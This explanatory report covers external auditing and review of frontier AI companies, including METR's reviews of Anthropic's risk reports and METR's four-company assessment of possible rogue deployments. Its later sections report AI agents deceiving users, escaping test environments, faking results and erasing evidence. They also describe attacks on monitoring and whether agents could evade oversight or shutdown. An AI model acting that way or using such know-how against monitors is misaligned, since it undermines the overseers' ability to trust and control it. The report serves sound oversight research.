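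An auditor at level 3 can examine anything and watches the company continuously. Detailed accounts of the company's computer use should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company might still tamper with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

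Level 4 is for that sceptic. Its methods come partly from arms control, and the authors suggest this level could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would inspect the company, whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing, and engineers would take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

The level describes how sure the auditor is, so a company can do badly at any level. For example, an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Readers would therefore learn little from a headline such as "passed a level 3 audit" unless they also knew the standard and the conclusion.

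Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all the companies in their scope because auditors can already do it and it gives the public more than the company's word. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Because the newest abilities are the least understood, and a level 1 audit of a single model reveals little about the rest of the company, they set a higher goal for these developers. They do not recommend level 3 or 4 yet because the methods are not ready.

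Their estimates suggest that a shortage of people is a bigger obstacle than money, since $1 million is a small expense for a leading developer. By their count, the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on safety tests of advanced AI. If governments or customers demand more audits than these people can do well, the audits will probably be rushed.

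### What access to a model's internals adds

In the same month, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) published a separate scale in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the audit proposal, but this scale covers only the access outsiders need to test a model for dangerous abilities. An evaluator could have the deepest access on the scale and still know nothing about how the company decides to release a model.

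AL1, the lowest of the three levels, gives evaluators "black-box" access, so they can send the model questions and read its answers. They can also use versions without refusal training, read the model's written reasoning and turn filters off. AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal numbers and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. AL3 gives "white-box" access to everything inside the model. The company also provides more information at each level, from a list of sensitive topics in the training data at AL1 to full internal test reports at AL3. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

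Grey-box access is useful because some failures are too rare to find by asking. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. If the dangerous answer is short and fixed, the evaluator can calculate its chance directly from these probabilities.

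Further training helps evaluators tell a model that lacks an ability from one that refuses or holds back. If a small amount of extra training makes the ability appear, the evaluator knows that the original low score was misleading. White-box access also lets researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for patterns associated with lying or sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour in openly available models that they had missed by questioning alone. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a company's closed model, so it was unknown how well these methods work there.

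Private information about the model helps evaluators interpret their results. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can show whether a model failed to answer because it could not or because the developer told it not to. Internal test results let evaluators notice when their own findings disagree with the company's. But documents cannot fully replace access to the model. An evaluator who has read a complete description of the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour that only examining the model's internals would reveal.

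Companies worry, with some reason, that deeper access will expose their secrets, since outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities. But evaluators can run many of these tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used a protected computing environment that hides each side's material from the other. The experiment covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

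The two scales use the same words slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's scores for possible next words in their level 1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access. In a report, the term "black-box testing" alone is therefore ambiguous. Both scales also require more than many evaluators get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

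### What the auditor has to report

A careful audit can still mislead if readers don't know who did it and under what limits. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist, which an auditor can publish separately or include in a longer report. It covers these questions:

- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and background.
- What they evaluated, for what purpose, and which changes would make the result out of date.
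- How they ran the tests and interpreted the scores.
- What access, time, computing power and money they had.
- How they were selected and who paid them.
- Who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

For each answer, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. The list overlaps with STREAM, the reporting standard for biological and chemical tests. STREAM deals mostly with the test, while an audit card also covers the relationship between the auditor and the company.

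Staufer and colleagues used the checklist to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside testers. Eighteen mentioned limitations, at least briefly. Seven described the evaluators' resources. Only three gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline, not the main evaluators. None specified what would make its findings obsolete.

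These scores, like STREAM's, measure only disclosure, and the three-point scale is coarse. An auditor could also fill in the card dishonestly. Even so, the missing items are easy to supply, and stating who paid for a test or how many days it lasted reveals nothing sensitive.

### Internal audit

Large companies often have their own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it examines. Even if the company hires an outside firm to do all of this work, it is still internal audit because the board commissions it and receives the results, whereas an external audit is supposed to give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

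An internal team can see more than outside auditors and stay longer. It can check who is using a model inside the company before release, a source of risk that Gomez and colleagues say outside tests mostly miss. It can also concentrate on longer-lasting matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Checking that needs fewer AI specialists, and the result may hold for much longer than a check of one model's behaviour, which soon goes out of date because leading developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which an employee leads the work and brings in outside specialists when necessary.

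Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public by itself. The head of internal audit works for the company, and the board can keep a damaging report private. But an external auditor who visits once a year would probably learn a lot from the internal team's records between visits, including the problems it reported and what managers did about them.

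### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies and charitable donors now fund most outside AI testing. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they recognise that this doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client even when the fee is fixed. In financial auditing, the failures at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients.

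The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested what would happen if plants did not choose or pay their auditors. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports studies of development programmes. The researchers put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

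Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements to check the reports. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The new rules made the reports more truthful and sharply reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely described as compliant. Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution, which shows that honest audits also changed how the companies behaved.

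The experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can corrupt the audit, and AI companies have at least as much reason to want a favourable report as a factory does. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and a shared legal limit, so a second team could measure the same emissions and check the first team's results. AI has only a few leading developers, and NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, many of them specialists. Random assignment could easily send a biology group to assess cyber risks. An accuracy bonus would also require a correct answer to compare with the auditor's, and many questions about AI risk don't have one.

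Repeat checks would transfer best to AI audits. A second team with the same access could redo part of an audit, for example by rerunning a test or rereading the release records. Brundage and colleagues want a public oversight body for auditors, similar to the one the United States created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal. They suggest that one way this body could inspect audits is by repeating parts of them. We can't tell from the Gujarat trial how well repeat checks would work alone, because the trial combined them with random assignment and central payment.

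Central payment would still leave AI evaluators under pressure, because they also depend on companies for access. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, but that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants laws to require outside evaluations. A legal right of access would probably relieve more of the pressure on a group like METR than a new source of fees would.

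Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but don't choose among them. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, but some are moving to exclude harm from AI. The proposal requires payment from someone other than the company only from level 3 upward. Levels 1 and 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend now, rely on disclosure and other conflict-of-interest rules, so the arrangement that failed in Gujarat could continue for years.

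### Whether tests can support an auditor's opinion

Even an independent auditor needs tests that work. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said the results become less reliable as researchers move from a single model to a product built around it, and then to several AI systems working together, because more things can vary. Reuel co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Audit Cards*, so she presumably thinks audits are still worth doing. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching.

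Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, accepts that it is hard to say at any given time whether the tests are sufficient, but says their results are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results carry over well to new settings, but he told NPR that tests have now provided fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal beyond it.

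These doubts matter much less when an auditor judges what a company did than when an auditor predicts how its model will behave. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 2, the auditor reports only that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A conclusion that a model is safe in ordinary use depends on the science that Reuel and Selsam consider inadequate. Auditors would do well to give the two kinds of conclusion separately, with a different degree of confidence for each.

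Moving up the assurance levels only partly solves this problem. The extra inspections at levels 3 and 4 mostly serve to catch a company that is lying, but an honest company can be wrong about its own model, particularly if the model behaves differently when tested. Access to the model's internals may eventually help auditors detect such differences. Until then, an auditor could rule out almost any deception by the company and still have to rely on the same imperfect tests of the model.

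## An outside review of one company's risk report: Anthropic, February 2026

An outside reviewer of a risk report has a narrower job than a full auditor. The reviewer examines the company's argument and some of the private evidence behind it, then judges whether the conclusion follows. METR did this in spring 2026 for one chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published the report in February, the first under its current policy. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

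The February report covers four risks and rates only automated research and development (R&D) as "very low" without qualification. Anthropic rated the risks of its models committing sabotage and of their helping small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It called the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons low, but with substantial uncertainty. The R&D chapter has the most confident rating but is the shortest, at five pages, compared with 45 for the sabotage chapter.

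### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic describes three dangers from AI that does research with little human help. Very fast progress in fields such as robotics or cyberwarfare could upset the balance of power within and between countries. A model with dangerous goals could use the technology it was developing to do unbounded harm. And if AI automated AI research itself, progress might speed up so much that many other risks would follow. The argument that none of this was close goes roughly like this:

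1. Such outcomes become plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.
2. AI research, the field Anthropic understands best, can serve as an early proxy for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, is not at or very close to the point of fully automating that work.
4. The risk is therefore very low, including from Anthropic's other models, which are weaker.

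Anthropic adds that the risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices.

Most of the evidence concerns the third step. Opus 4.6 solved only about 21 of 45 problems on average in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems that engineers have confirmed to be solvable. But Anthropic's two internal tests of AI research are more relevant, and Anthropic could no longer use either to rule much out. In one, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. In the other, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve, and it estimated, with low confidence, that the pace had been relatively steady for about a year.

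That left a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks) could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of them did. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of loosely defined work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

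### What METR saw and how it graded the argument

METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a small team a private supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants. Anthropic later shared examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and its results on an index of general capability. METR could also draw on private material from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage.

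The reviewers picked out five claims and graded the reasoning and the information behind each. A "significant" issue casts real doubt on a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. A "critical" one would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. These are the grades in the updated version of the review:

| Claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
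| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields, with AI research as the proxy | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same holds if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |
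| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

The grades make the argument look stronger than METR thought it was. METR gave no "critical" grades, but only because it had evidence from elsewhere. Without that evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues critical if the answers were not good enough.

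### The objections

Several of the objections concern the survey. The lowest answer staff could give to the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggests adding an option such as "very unlikely", below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter category of safeguards at stake, and the opening lines told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision about those safeguards. A label on the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers the wording and the small sample minor problems.

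Anthropic's follow-up is harder to assess. Five of the 16 had at first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

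METR also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, however good the questionnaire. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it sceptical of people's estimates of what AI does for their work. It is especially sceptical when they have to guess the upper limit of a model's abilities after barely using it. Anthropic had acknowledged that staff based their answers partly on using earlier checkpoints, not the final model.

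METR raised two further objections that would remain even if the survey were perfect. One is that AI research could speed up dramatically before it is fully automated. Progress might be much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. This seems the most important of METR's points, because a better survey about replacing researchers wouldn't answer it.

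The other is that Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as the early proxy. METR thinks the assumption is probably right, but says it lacks the expertise to check this in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic could support the assumption by comparing models with human experts or running uplift trials in several fields. In a field where models are still very weak, simple benchmark scores might be enough.

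### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR says it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. The material Anthropic shared in correspondence also pointed towards lower risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

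This is a reasonable way to reach a view about Opus 4.6, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because months of uneventful public use can only come after release. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research inside Anthropic, where automation could begin without outsiders hearing of it. For a more capable model, a developer would need convincing evidence before release, which METR's recommendations aim to provide. METR wants a larger and more neutral survey, and it wants Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency or spending on the various inputs to AI research.

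### Why there are two versions

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. In the original, METR assessed the risk report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make in response and left out two criticisms.

The first concerned the statement that none of the survey's participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this as a no, but told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR graded this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

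The second change was that the risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the survey question, which was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. A reader could therefore think staff had ruled out the model replacing a researcher even after large improvements, which they had not been asked about.

Both corrections make the report more accurate without adding evidence, and METR's main objections are the same in both versions of its review. METR directs readers to the original review because it covers the report as METR received it. In the updated version, METR grades the presentation of the evidence "sufficient" and mentions only in the appendix that Anthropic had miscounted an answer. METR also promised to update the review again if Anthropic's revised text differed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

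### Anthropic's control over publication

Anthropic checked the review before publication because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement. It could redact sensitive information, and METR could then say that it had. Anthropic made no redactions. It also had a general right to veto the whole review. METR accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, but wants to drop it in future.

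This kind of veto could distort the public record, since readers would see only the reviews a company had allowed. That is less worrying here because Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had been published. Anthropic's current policy, as written, is better because reviewers under its formal process may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

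The same policy sets a target of 30 days for public comments. METR's comments took about nine weeks, from the first private documents to publication. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the February report's conclusion nor METR's review applied to it.

### What only the review revealed

A careful reader of the February report could already see that the research tests no longer ruled much out, and that the argument therefore depended mostly on the survey, which was small and used a 50% threshold. Anthropic had also disclosed the five initial dissenters, but in the system card for Opus 4.6, where a reader of the risk report might not look.

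Only METR's review showed how the survey had presented its questions, that staff had no way to say that the chance was far below 50%, and that one person had never answered the main question. In Anthropic's favour, METR also found the report's summaries of the survey and of the pace of progress generally consistent with the fuller information it had received. An outsider could not have checked this from the public text.

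### The reviews of sabotage and of biological risk

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, and the reviewers examined the five redacted passages as well as the argument. They also received answers to more than two dozen questions. They found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in some places. METR also published this review in two versions, for drafts of 11 February and 3 March.

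An earlier trial of the method shows what a reviewer can gain from seeing private text and asking questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and told METR how much effective computing power had grown from one model to the next. The figure mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the models' similarity to earlier ones, which the public could not check. METR's questions also helped Anthropic discover that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

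The chapter on automated R&D had no redactions for METR to comment on, but this did not make it more open. Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether it was right to leave out the rest. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to judge each redaction's scope, stated justification and effect on their disagreements, but this check can miss evidence that was never in the report.

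METR did not examine the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio did a pilot review of Anthropic's case in that area. Its approach suggests that even where most of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, an assessor who sees the private data behind a risk judgement and can ask follow-up questions could still publish its own conclusion about the risk. SecureBio's general rules for testing models limit redactions much as Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does, and require SecureBio to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Those rules are stricter than the terms METR accepted for its pilot, though SecureBio wrote them for testing models, not reviewing documents.

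### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release. No outside review of this report seems to have appeared by early September, but METR's previous review took nine weeks, so the absence of one doesn't yet mean much.

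Since 29 April, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report. Thezvi thinks it should request one at least next time.

### A reviewer tests the case the company makes

Risk reports add transparency, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review only partly reduces this reliance. In the 2025 pilot, METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

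The company also chooses which risks to write about. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber attacks out of the main risks in its August report. A reviewer assigned one chapter at a time could find every chapter sound and never ask whether a risk is missing. An evaluator can avoid this by building its own account of the risk, as METR attempted across four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

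Even a well-argued chapter can describe safeguards that are not fully in place. The February report lists filters against help with biological weapons among Anthropic's protections. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. A reviewer could have checked the logic of the February argument closely without discovering this gap.

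## One assessment across four companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. METR chose this question itself, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports it judged the case Anthropic had chosen to make. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

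### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

Outside testing usually happens shortly before a company releases a model. By then the company's staff may already have been using it, perhaps in a version without safeguards. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, so testing at release does not adequately manage the risk.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes ways an internal model could do harm. It could sabotage the code that researchers use for experiments, hide inconvenient results or steer staff towards dead ends. A malicious employee could also use a model without safeguards to harm the company or the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared accidents with internal models to a new airplane falling on people on the ground during a test flight.

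The danger also depends on the company, because the same model is riskier at one that gives its agents wide access and seldom checks what they do. An evaluator who tests only the model will learn little about the company's access rules or monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for judging the risk from misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

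A schedule that doesn't depend on launches should also spare evaluators some of the rush before a release. But a company can delay a launch if a test goes badly, whereas no particular decision has to wait for a periodic report. The results also go out of date. METR published its report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and some of the agents it assessed were probably no longer the best by then because developers release new models so often.

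### From negotiation to publication

METR had no established template for the pilot, so it had to work out the terms with each company. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the exercise and negotiating the agreements.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before answering). The companies also provided information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests on the models and combined the results with system cards and other public sources.

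METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before planned publication, it sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on METR's review of Anthropic's chapter on automated research, which METR had published eleven days earlier and Anthropic could have vetoed. A company in the pilot could still withhold the evidence for a conclusion, but once it had approved the use of its information, it couldn't stop METR from publishing the conclusion.

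### Means, motive and opportunity

METR based its assessment on six key facts, which it grouped under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. An agent would need all three to start a rogue deployment.

On means, METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. On tasks where people can easily check progress, such as finding software flaws or rebuilding an existing program, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.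 In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

The evidence on motive came mostly from real incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or faking results. METR took the cases from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each one on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that ignored an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the evidence.

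METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That second finding is reassuring only to the extent that the companies noticed and reported what their agents did. The 44 incidents also don't measure how often agents misbehave, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

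On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company that monitors the reasoning is likely to notice a harmful plan. METR based this partly on private information about the models' architecture and on how the models performed on four benchmarks when they could not write out their reasoning. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could fail.

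Some of the evidence on monitoring came from a separate exercise at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR still thought these would be very hard for current models to exploit. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught him or her almost immediately.

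METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months.

The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company investigating. METR did not claim that every company would notice a rogue deployment during normal operations, and its finding that monitoring quality varied is a reason to doubt that they all would.

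### What METR conceded, and what it got in return

METR says that its broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. But it acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it disclosed several compromises in a note to the report.

The most serious weakness is that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. This provision made it much easier for companies to agree to an unprecedented process, and without it METR might have had fewer than four participants. But it also let a company see its private report before deciding whether to stay. If a fifth company had joined and METR had found that it hardly monitored its agents at all, that company could have withdrawn, and the public would have read a more favourable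 report about the other four.

Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out, because they know only which companies finished, not which ones started. They also can't treat silence as bad news, as they could if they knew that a developer had run a test and not published the result. The option to leave may also have given companies some influence over the evidence, because METR knew that a company might leave if pressed too hard. METR could remove most of this problem by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

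Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. In return, METR saw material that companies rarely show to outsiders, such as raw reasoning and details of model architecture. METR says that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the public report contains cuts that readers can't see. METR acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. At the top of the report, it states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can't check that judgement without the missing details.

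METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. This avoided losing goodwill over minor disputes, and a careful researcher would drop many weak claims anyway. But METR doesn't say whether it held favourable claims to the same standard. If it cut weak criticism and kept equally weak praise, the report would be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true.

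Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so companies could take part without fear of being ranked last. But if one company has much weaker monitoring than the others, a rogue deployment is most likely to succeed there, and a general statement that monitoring varied doesn't tell customers or regulators which company it is. Avoiding comparisons also gives the companies less reason to compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute's grades compare companies openly but rely on much less private evidence.

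METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Most of the compromises could make the companies look better than they should, so the report's warnings are probably more reliable than its reassurances. The report still found that small rogue deployments were plausible, even though the companies had several ways to soften that finding. There is more reason to doubt its finding that larger ones would fail, though this rests partly on tests that METR ran itself.

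### Why METR needs the companies if it doesn't take their money

One reader commented under METR's summary of the report that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's finances support this, although METR doesn't depend on the companies mainly for money.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Donations fund the organisation, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free usage credits (tokens). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the companies subsidise some of its ordinary work.

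With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for much of its use of public models, but it can't buy unreleased models or internal records, which only the companies can provide. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access for organisations like METR still depends on company policy.

### The second exercise: one company in more depth

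In the pilot report, METR said it tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. METR now lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, which matches the dates of a report it published on 5 November. Unlike the first report, the new one covers only Anthropic and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

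METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

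The result depends partly on which models METR counts, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Those answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR has good reason from its earlier trials to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

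Access to unreleased models mattered. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included. Thezvi also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for.

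At the same time, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

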